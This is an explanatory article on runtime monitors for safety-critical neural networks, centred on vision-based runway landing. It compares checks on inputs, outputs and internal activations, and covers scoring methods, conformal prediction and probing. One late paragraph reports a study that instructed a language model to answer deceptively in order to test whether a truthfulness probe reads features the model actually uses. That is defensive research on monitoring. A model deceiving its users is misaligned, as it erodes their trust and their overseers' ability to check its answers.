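# Runtime monitoring of a neural network's internal representations, compared with monitoring its inputs and outputs

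## What a runtime monitor does and the three places it can look

A runtime monitor runs alongside a deployed machine-learning model and accepts or rejects each of its predictions. Engineers propose such monitors for systems like self-driving cars or aircraft that find the runway with a camera, where a wrong prediction could injure people and nobody can show beforehand that the model will always be right. The monitor controls which predictions the rest of the system may use, but does not change the model.

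### From image to activations to output

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. The first layer receives the input as numbers; for a colour photograph, these are the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. One layer's activations are the next layer's input, and the last layer produces the prediction. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions on labelled examples come close to the labels. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with each input. The vector of activations at a chosen layer is the network's internal representation of the input.

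In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network of this kind to locate the four corners of a runway. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, which the network divides into 256 square patches. Successive layers turn each patch into a vector of 384 activations, mixing in information from the other patches, so the network holds about 98,000 activations just before its last step. For each corner, that step computes a score for every patch from the patch's vector, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the patch centres as the corner's position. The output is eight numbers, two coordinates for each corner. The team deliberately gave the last step only about 1,500 learned weights, so that nearly all the work of finding the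 runway has to happen in the activations.

A monitor can attach at the input, at the output or at the activations in between. For a network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image, an input monitor might test whether the image is unusually dark, and an output monitor might test whether the corners form a shape that a runway could have. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three locations to sort monitors that work separately from the model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also names three targets for monitoring. The third is the "situation representation", its term for the machine equivalent of situation awareness, and Valentin and colleagues apply that term to the activations.

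A check on the input can stop an image before the network runs, whereas internal and output checks need the network to run at least partway. An internal monitor also depends on the network's weights. If engineers retrain the network, the same runway will produce different activations, and they will have to fit the monitor again.

### The runtime assurance loop

Detecting a bad prediction helps only if the system can do something else instead. Runtime assurance keeps a system safe in operation by detecting untrustworthy outputs and switching to a safe fallback. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic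 system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled it up.

The loop behind that rescue starts when a primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor compares the proposal with the state of the system. If the proposal is safe, it passes through unaltered; otherwise a backup controller replaces or modifies it. The cycle repeats with the next measurement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the classic version, the Simplex architecture, in which the backup is a verified baseline controller. Because the monitor and the backup can be far simpler than the primary controller, engineers can verify them thoroughly and need not repeat that work each time the primary controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues caution that this arrangement raises confidence in safety, but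 engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

Perception makes the loop harder to build. The F-16's system could calculate the danger from the aircraft's motion and height, without information about the pilot's state of mind. A monitor on a camera network usually has no simpler instrument that also finds runway corners, so it has to rely on indirect signs that the network's answer is wrong. The fallback also differs, depending on what other sources are available. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a system in which a Kalman filter (a standard algorithm for combining sensor readings) merges the camera's position estimate with other measurements, so rejecting a prediction can mean leaving out one reading. If the camera is the only source left, the fallback is more drastic, such as breaking off the approach.

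### Why testing before deployment is not enough

For large passenger aircraft, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate reliability of that order by running the software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once in about ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is about 114,000 years with ten copies running around the clock, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A proper test would take longer, because one failure is very weak statistical evidence.

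DO-178C, the software standard for commercial aircraft, treats testing as only one part of verification because, as Valentin and colleagues point out, tests alone cannot show that errors are absent. Reviewers of ordinary aviation software can also trace each piece of code back to a written requirement and inspect the reasoning. Most of that other evidence is unavailable for a neural network, since nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a learned algorithm's behaviour is essentially determined by data, rather than by instructions as in a classical algorithm. Ferreira and colleagues add that there are too many possible camera images to cover with tests, and that a network's own scores are an unreliable warning because it can return wrong answers with high confidence.

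The US Federal Aviation Administration relies more on testing and design review. Its 2024 roadmap for AI, quoted by Unmanned Airspace, separates "learned" AI, which is static, from AI that keeps learning in service. The agency says safety assurance for learned AI can take place during design and validation, with in-service monitoring then part of the aircraft's continuing safety programme. Such monitoring differs from a component that rejects individual predictions. The agency's position is much easier to defend for a less critical function that may fail once in 100,000 hours than for one that may fail once in a billion hours. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, ten copies of the less critical function would show a first failure after about fourteen months.

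### The landing task

Vision-based landing lets an aircraft find its position relative to the runway when satellite navigation or the radio beams of the instrument landing system are degraded or missing (*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, 2026). A typical system works in three stages (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025). First, a detector finds the runway in the full camera image and crops the image around it. A bad crop degrades both later stages. Next, a second network locates features such as the runway's four corners. Finally, a geometric calculation uses the corners to work out the aircraft's position and orientation, together called its pose.

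The geometric step relies on the fact that the real coordinates of the corners are known. For any trial pose, a model of the camera gives the place in the image where each corner ought to appear. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, write the search for the best pose as

minimise over p and R:  Σᵢ ‖ yᵢ − project(ξᵢ, p, R) ‖²

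where p is the position, R the orientation, ξᵢ the real location of corner i, and yᵢ the place in the image where the network found it. The answer is the pose whose predicted corners lie closest to the network's.

Small errors in yᵢ can produce large errors in p. The camera usually photographs the runway from several kilometres away, where the runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image. According to Valentin and colleagues, errors above two pixels can then move the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. As a rough illustration, if apparent width were the only cue, measuring nine pixels instead of ten would make an aircraft 4 kilometres out appear about 440 metres farther away, because apparent width is inversely proportional to distance. Their network has a median error of 1.9 pixels on test images, which they consider typically acceptable.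 The mean is 4.4 pixels because of a long tail of images in which something hides much of the runway or part of it lies outside the frame. A monitor has to detect these high-error images in flight, without labels.

### Three overlapping sets of inputs

An input can be unsuitable for three different reasons, and each corresponds to a set of inputs with its own boundary.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which its makers intend it to work. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use one for runway detection in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. It requires clear daylight, distinctive runway markings and a fully visible runway. The aircraft must also be inside a landing cone that extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and up to 4 degrees to either side, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with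 further limits on its attitude.

The training distribution covers inputs like those in the training data, and anything else is out of distribution (OOD). The boundary between the two is blurry. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, with no obvious step at which the photographs became OOD.

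The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is acceptably correct. All other inputs are out of model scope (OMS). Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a classifier f as all inputs x for which f(x) equals the true answer. A network that estimates coordinates never matches the true answer exactly, so somebody has to choose a tolerance, and a looser tolerance gives a larger scope. The scope is also specific to one model, since another network trained on the same data will fail on different images. Nobody can determine the full scope, because that would require the correct answer for every possible input.

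Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD, reasoning that developers collect training data to represent the ODD. In practice, some training data can fall outside it. When they checked LARD, a public collection of runway approach images, only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images fell inside the landing cone.

Three landing images show how the sets differ. In one, the aircraft is 6 degrees to the side of the runway's centreline on a clear morning. The image is outside the ODD, even though it is sharp and the network may well find all four corners. The surest way to detect this is from the aircraft's measured position. Leaving the ODD can also do direct harm. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) notes that a pose calculation that uses only corners may fail altogether if a corner leaves the frame late in the approach.

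An aircraft in the middle of the cone at noon, with a camera that has drifted out of focus, meets every listed condition of the ODD, but the training set contains no blurred runways. Dario and colleagues made such test images by adding blur and noise to the pictures and leaving the recorded positions unchanged, so no check on position can detect the problem. The network can still be right on unfamiliar images. At the first brightening step in Guérin and colleagues' example, the classifier was right four times out of five, so a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar photograph would have rejected mostly correct answers.

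The last image is sharp, well lit and much like thousands in the training set, but the network still places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Valentin and colleagues (2025) show an error of exactly this size. Errors on familiar data are to be expected because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, a training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, and training may not find the best weights. Checks on operating conditions and on similarity to the training data would both pass this image.

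### Scoring a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures for comparing monitors, and Dario and colleagues reduced them to simple counts. Safety gain is the share of all inputs that are errors the monitor catches. Residual hazard is the share that are errors it misses. Availability cost is the share that are correct predictions it wrongly rejects. Suppose a landing network processes 1,000 images and gets 120 of them wrong, with these invented results:

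| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Prediction correct | 110 | 770 | 880 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

The safety gain is 75/1,000, or 0.075. The residual hazard is 0.045 and the availability cost is 0.110. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the error rate of the unmonitored network, here 0.120. Of the 815 predictions the monitor accepts, 45 are wrong, about 5.5% compared with 12% without the monitor. However, more than half of the rejections are false alarms. Safety gain means little by itself, because a monitor that rejected every prediction would achieve the maximum of 0.120, with an availability cost of 0.880.

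Counting errors this way assumes that they are all equally dangerous. The original definitions by Guerin and colleagues are more general. They compare the system's expected safety and expected mission success with and without the monitor, averaged over the ODD. Under these definitions, safety gain can be negative because a needless rejection may itself create danger; for example, breaking off a landing close to the ground carries some risk.

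Most monitors produce a score, and an engineer picks the threshold above which they reject. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises how well the score performs across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If wrong predictions are the positive cases, the invented set has 120 × 880 = 105,600 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction, and an AUROC of 0.9 means the wrong prediction scores higher in 95,040 of them.

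AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, which matters a great deal in aviation. The invented monitor catches 62.5% of errors and rejects 12.5% of correct predictions. If the network improves to one error in 1,000 images, those two rates and the AUROC can stay the same. In a million images, the monitor would then catch 625 errors and raise 124,875 false alarms, or about 200 for each error caught, compared with fewer than two in the table. An AUROC also depends on whether the experimenters count wrong predictions or unfamiliar images as positive cases. Guérin and colleagues argue that a very good result on unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety.

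## How monitors of inputs and outputs work, and which errors they miss

### Limits on operating conditions

The simplest input monitor is a list of limits on readings from other sensors. Dario and colleagues built one for their landing cone. It takes the aircraft's position and attitude at the moment of the photograph and accepts the image only if all six values are in range:

| Reading | Accepted range |
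|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Descent angle | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Lateral angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The monitor decides without using the pixels or the network, so retraining the network does not change its rules. An engineer can trace each limit to a requirement and test readings just inside and just outside it. Dario and colleagues think such rules can be verified and certified, which is an advantage over monitors learned from data.

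*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of limits of this kind. A drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A network searched the camera images for mannequins, which represented people. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees. Six of the twelve flights broke at least one limit, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. On 587 hand-labelled images from the whole campaign, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. On the images inside the ODD, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

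That improvement depends on how often the team flew outside the limits, so an aircraft that rarely leaves its ODD would gain much less. Inside the ODD, the network still missed about one mannequin in eight, and no limit on height or speed could have flagged those misses.

To check position limits, the monitor also needs the aircraft's position, which Dario and colleagues assume comes from a GPS-like sensor. If satellite navigation fails, the monitor could lose this input just when the camera matters most. Other parts of the ODD are harder to check. The LARD images have no record of weather or lighting, so the monitor could check whether the aircraft is inside the cone but not whether it is flying in clear daylight.

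### Statistics of the image

A dirty lens breaks no limit on position. To find faults like this, a monitor can reduce each image to a few numbers and compare them with the training images. Torens and colleagues use four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average grey level of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255.
- Saturation is the average colour saturation, also divided by 255.
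- Entropy measures how widely the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels. The formula is H = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels at level i, and dividing by the maximum of 8 gives the final value. A low value suggests low contrast.
- The edges value is the share of pixels where brightness changes abruptly, according to a standard edge filter with a fixed cut-off.

Engineers compute each property for every training image and fit each property's values with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. They set cut-offs at extreme quantiles, such as the lowest and highest 1%. The monitor computes the same properties for each new image and rejects it if any value falls outside its cut-offs. With four properties and 1% cut from each end, the monitor falsely rejects between 2% and 8% of images that are just like the training set, depending on how often the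 same image is extreme in more than one property.

Checking each image property against its own interval can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a very bright image with few edges. To detect such combinations, Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x contains the image's property values, μ contains the training averages, and Σ describes how the properties vary together. The distance is large when the combination is rare in training, even if each value alone is common.

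On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so it stayed within every operating limit. Brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same as on the other flights, but the edges value was at most 0.01 in every blurred image and at least 0.1 in every image in the comparison set. Any cut-off between those values would have separated the two groups, but a monitor without the edges property would probably have missed the fault.

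A few averages contain little information about what an image shows. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that this family of methods is good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but misses subtler changes in content. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer images may later be used on people in winter clothes. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images, has a better chance of detecting such changes. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar. But two networks can learn different features from the same data, so the monitored network may still make an error on an image that the autoencoder rebuilds well.

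Even training a monitor on a network's past mistakes may not help if its only inputs are operating conditions and image quality. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) recorded when an object detector missed objects in road scenes, then trained several classifiers to predict these misses from the weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. A decision tree achieved a safety gain of 0.193 at an availability cost of 0.206, while rejecting images at random achieved a gain of 0.202 at a cost of 0.236. Two other monitors, a small neural network and the team's own set of readable rules, raised far fewer false alarms but had safety gains of only 0.033 and 0.018.

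These figures are rough, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. Even so, none of the monitors came close to separating errors from correct predictions.

### Why a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would still miss errors

A better measure of familiarity would not solve the problem. Guérin and colleagues showed this by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and counting the errors it missed.

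The researchers used three standard collections of small images and two network designs. They paired the ordinary test images in each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial images, which have small changes computed to make a network fail. Testing both networks on each of the 27 unfamiliar sets gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could work out which images a perfect detector would reject.

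In more than half of the 18 scenarios with objects from outside the network's classes, the perfect detector missed over 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. Rejecting all unfamiliar images should work especially well in these scenarios, because every answer the network can give for such an object is wrong. The detector missed a larger share of errors in the scenarios with altered or adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct predictions. One of the networks misclassified even 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

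The share of missed errors depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If half of all images show new kinds of object, a detector that flags exactly those images catches about 95% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred shows a new kind of object, the same detector catches about 17%, because most errors occur on familiar images. Routine landings at well-mapped airports are probably closer to the one-in-a-hundred case.

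Guérin and colleagues also ran six real monitors through the 54 scenarios. The comparison came out differently when they scored the monitors on catching errors instead of recognising unfamiliar images. One monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its score on unfamiliar images could therefore pass over the one that catches the most errors.

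Ferreira and colleagues still consider input monitors useful, and these monitors are easier to engineer because they are independent of the network. In their view, input monitors are effective if the ODD is clearly defined and the network reliably makes no errors inside it. Landing networks do not yet meet the second condition, as the 184-metre error on an ordinary-looking image shows.

### Confidence and energy scores

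Output monitors start from the network's answer. A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive values that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest output monitor rejects a prediction if the largest softmax value is below a threshold. Softmax only normalises the logits into values that look like probabilities, and Ferreira and colleagues give this as a reason why networks are overconfident.

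Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give the top class a value of 0.997, and so do logits of 3, −3 and −4. If a network tends to produce lower logits for unfamiliar images, softmax hides this. The energy score keeps it:

S = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For the two examples, S is about 8.0 and 3.0. The monitor rejects predictions with a low S.

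Both scores take little computation and are easy to add to an existing classifier, but a wrong answer with one very large logit passes both checks. According to Ferreira and colleagues, scores of this type have shown promise in detecting new objects, corrupted images and adversarial images, but seem to do worse at detecting a model's actual errors. These scores also suit classifiers best. A network that outputs the coordinates of runway corners, for example, has no classes to compare, so its monitor needs another measure of uncertainty.

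### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. All of them process the same image, and the monitor measures how far apart their answers are. For M networks that place a corner at y₁ to y_M, with average ȳ, a natural measure is

s² = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ yₘ − ȳ ‖²

The monitor accepts the prediction if five networks place the corner within a pixel of each other, and rejects it if their estimates are scattered over twenty pixels. A related method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network several times on the same image, randomly switching off some units each time, and measures how much the results vary.

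Both methods multiply the computing time. The landing networks that Valentin and colleagues tested in 2025 process 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop, so running five one after another would reduce this to 6 to 12.

Disagreement is useful only if the networks make different mistakes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* provides some evidence that they can. It compares two runway detectors from the same family and shows no clear relation between how accurately each one placed its box in a given image. But both detectors were very accurate, so the comparison mostly concerns small misplacements. Networks trained on the same images may share a larger mistake, which the monitor would miss because their outputs agree.

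### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's measured errors into a margin with a statistical guarantee. The method needs a set of calibration images that have known answers and played no part in training. For a runway detector that draws a box around the runway, it works as follows:

1. For each of the n calibration images, measure how far the true runway extends beyond the predicted box on each of the four sides. The value is negative if the box has room to spare.
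2. For each side, sort the n values from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α/4)(n + 1), rounded up. Here α is the acceptable failure rate.
3. In operation, move each side of every predicted box outwards by that side's value.

The enlarged box then contains the whole runway with a probability of at least 1 − α. Dividing α by four allows for a failure on any of the four sides. In the runway experiments, the target was 70%, and the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases. For one detector, the margin averaged about 9 pixels per side.

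The guarantee requires the images in operation to resemble the calibration images, so it no longer holds once the lens is dirty. It also holds only on average over many images. In this version, every box grows by the same number of pixels, so the margin cannot help a monitor tell a good prediction from a bad one. That would require a margin that varies from image to image. The runway paper suggests combining conformal prediction with ensembles, and a monitor could then reject any box whose margin is too wide to be useful.

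Very low failure rates require a lot of data. The position in step 2 cannot be larger than n, so n must be at least 4/α − 1. For α = 0.3, 13 images are enough, but a failure rate of one in a million would require about four million.

### Whether the corners fit a real runway

In their 2025 paper on predictive uncertainty, Valentin and colleagues built a monitor for a network that predicts the four corners of a runway. The network estimates its own error for each corner. Engineers know the runway's shape in advance, so a geometric test can then check whether the four predictions are compatible with each other.

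For each coordinate, the network outputs a position μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the true position y. Apart from a constant, this is

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ

for a single coordinate. A small σ makes any error costly, while a large σ is costly in itself, so the best choice is a σ that matches the typical size of the error. On validation images, the network's average error was 0.80 pixels and its typical σ was about 1 pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and the team suggests increasing each σ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

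These results may be too favourable for runways the network has never seen, because the team split the LARD images at random into training and validation sets. Dario and colleagues avoided a random split because images of the same runway are so similar that information leaks from one set to the other.

A monitor could simply reject predictions with a large σ. However, σ is reliable only on images that the network handles well, and elsewhere it can be small when the error is large. The team therefore adapted a test that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals:

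1. Find the aircraft pose that best fits the four predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ.
2. Calculate where the real corners would appear in the image from that pose.
3. For each of the eight coordinates, take the difference r between the predicted and calculated positions. After a correction for the fitting in step 1, add up the squares of r/σ to get a total T.
4. Reject the prediction if T exceeds a threshold.

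The threshold comes from theory. If the errors follow the predicted Gaussians, T follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because there are eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns. The chance that T exceeds a value t is then exp(−t/2), so a threshold of 9.2 gives false alarms on 1% of good predictions.

This test catches the 184-metre error because no pose fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, which makes T large. When the team simulated the same fault on all its validation images, the values of T were clearly separate from those of the normal predictions, which closely followed the theoretical curve. This is good evidence that the test catches one type of fault at one size, but the experiment did not measure what share of the network's natural errors the test would catch.

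The test misses some errors because it has only two degrees of freedom. The four corners can move in eight independent ways, but six of these look like a movement or rotation of the aircraft, and the fit in step 1 absorbs them. For example, if the network predicts a runway that is a tenth too small, the corners closely match the view from farther back on the same approach path, so T stays low even though the estimated position is wrong by hundreds of metres. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated.

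### Consistency over time

A monitor can also compare each prediction with the previous one. If p is the estimated position, v the aircraft's velocity from another sensor and Δt the time between images, a simple rule is to reject the new estimate when

‖ pₜ − pₜ₋₁ − v Δt ‖ > τ

for some tolerance τ. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second moves 7 metres between images if the camera takes ten per second. A sudden jump of 184 metres is therefore impossible. For object detectors, similar rules look for objects that flicker in and out of view. Dario and colleagues note that consistency checks take expert knowledge of the application and rarely transfer to another one.

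These checks work best on brief errors. Salvi and colleagues describe a driving system that keeps track of a stopped car ahead even when the detector misses it in a few images. After nine misses in a row, the system stops tracking the car, and five more lead to a crash. At the assumed rate of ten images per second, these 14 misses take 1.4 seconds. Errors can easily last that long, because consecutive images are nearly identical and a network that fails on one is likely to fail on the next. A steady error in scale is also hard to detect. If the estimated distance is always 11% too large, the aircraft seems to move 7.8 metres between images instead of 7, a difference that ordinary noise could hide.

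### An ordinary image with a confident, consistent wrong answer

Every check described above could accept the same wrong prediction. In a hypothetical case, an aircraft is in the middle of the landing cone, 4 kilometres from the runway on a clear day. The camera is clean, and all four image properties are near their training averages. As in the earlier example, the network predicts a runway 9 pixels wide instead of 10, but this time it also reduces the length in proportion and gives each corner a σ of about 1 pixel. The predicted corners therefore fit a real runway seen from about 440 metres farther back. Other networks trained on the same images make the same mistake, and the error persists over the next twenty images.

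Tighter thresholds would not help much, because the monitor would also reject many correct predictions whose inputs and outputs look the same as those of the error. An independent measurement of distance would expose the error, but it may not be available when the aircraft depends on its camera. The remaining option is to monitor the network's internal representations. Valentin and colleagues (2026) argue that an image can look valid and produce a confident answer while the internal features that the network normally uses to find the runway are missing.

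## What activations can reveal that inputs and outputs do not

### What processing can and cannot add

A network computes its activations from the input, so an internal monitor has no extra source of facts about the runway. Information theory makes this limit exact. The mutual information between an image X and some fact Y, such as the true distance to the runway, is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y beforehand and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has X. According to the data processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, set out for machine learning, no function of X can have more mutual information with Y than X has. If Z stands for the activations at a layer and O for the output that the network computes from them, then

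I(O; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The activations contain at least as much information as the output, and at most as much as the image.

In some networks, the activations preserve all the information in the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that language models of the standard design almost surely produce different activations for different prompts, and they recovered exact prompts from the activations alone. Rounding the network's numbers to save memory can break this property. The proof covers text models, but an image network may well discard some detail.

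The inequality still applies when Y is the question of whether this particular network will get this particular image wrong. With a copy of the weights and enough computing power, an input monitor could predict every error that an internal monitor can, simply by running the network itself. Real input monitors are much simpler than that, and for them the form of the information matters. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code can do nothing with it. They therefore define usable information, written I_V, as the information that a limited set of predictors V can extract. Computation can increase it. If t is the decryption step and V is a set of ordinary language-processing programs, then

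I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

The layers of a network can turn an image of 150,000 pixel values into features from which a very small classifier can make good predictions.

A monitor may still fail to extract information that the activations contain. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a word's part of speech, either from the activations of the language model BERT or from simpler word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information as the word vectors. Yet in six of eleven languages the classifiers extracted slightly less from BERT, which the team attributes to limited training data. Engineers who fit an internal monitor to a few thousand images could have the same problem.

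### Two internal states with the same output

A toy network shows what the output leaves out. Its last step, often called the head, scores a patch of the image for the presence of a runway edge. The score depends on two features, which are properties that the network encodes in its activations: a is the strength of a runway-edge feature, and b is the strength of a colour tint. The head computes

y = 2a + 2b

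The network could have learned to give the tint weight because most runway pictures in its training set came from one simulator with a bluish cast. A second network, trained on more varied pictures, computes y = 2a.

| Patch | a | b | First network, 2a + 2b | Second network, 2a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, no tint | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tint, no edge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

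The first network gives a score of 2 to both a real edge and a tinted patch of grass, so no output monitor can distinguish them by this score, whatever its threshold. An internal monitor that requires a > 0.5 accepts the edge and rejects the grass. An input monitor could detect the tint but could not determine whether it matters, because the same patch causes an error in one network and does not affect the other. Ferreira and colleagues give a similar reason for monitoring activations, namely that the training data do not fully describe what a network has learned.

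Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves y unchanged. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that any layer with more inputs than outputs has directions like this one, which together form its null space. The last step of Valentin and colleagues' landing network reduces the 384 activations of each patch to four scores, one per corner, so at least 380 independent directions have no effect on the scores.

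Activations in these directions can provide useful warnings. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes heavily altered images whose activations changed only within the null space. The altered images look like nothing in the training set, but the classifier remains highly confident. On photographs of textures, a score based on the angle between the activations and the directions that affect the output detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.955, better than the scores based on outputs. On photographs of plants and animals, where classes differ subtly, scores based only on activations did worse because they ignore which class the image most resembles. Combining both kinds of information gave an average AUROC of 0.909 over four test sets, compared with 0.866 for the best alternative. All these figures measure the detection of unfamiliar images, not of errors.

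In the toy network, the size of the hidden part is not enough. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) split into a visible part and a hidden part:

(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)
(0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5)

Both hidden parts have a length of 0.71, so the angle score is the same for both states, and a monitor needs more information to separate them. If nearly all training patches lie along the a axis, the monitor could use the distance from that axis, which is 0 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). Its designers could also find out which direction represents edges and which represents tint.

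### Whether the model uses a feature

Suppose the toy network also encodes cloud cover as a third feature, c, and the head gives it a weight of zero. Cloud cover then has no influence on the score, but a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, could still detect it perfectly. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found a similar result in controlled tests on real networks, where probes could extract properties with high accuracy even when the task did not require them.

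Ablation tests whether a feature matters by removing it and watching the output. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction in activation space, the experimenter replaces the activation vector h with

h′ = h − Σ fᵢ dᵢ

summing over the features to remove, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. In the toy network, removing b from the state (0, 1) lowers the score from 2 to 0, whereas removing c never changes it.

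Almost any damage to the activations can make a network perform worse, so a change in the output after a property is removed does not prove that the network used that property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this removal test to language models, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the controls. Removing the property should reduce performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and adding the property back should restore most of the performance.

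In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 language model. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They then split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

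Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time, so the reversals were not a sign of general breakdown. But the gap narrowed when the team ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, with 12.2% reversed for the shared features and 8.5% for those specific to the probe. The features that ranked high for the probe had some influence on the answers, but much less than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

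In other networks, ablation has shown even less connection between what probes can read and what the network uses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a design that repeatedly refines two internal states. Probes could read a problem's constraints from those states, but removing the probes' directions had either weak effects or effects similar to removing random directions.

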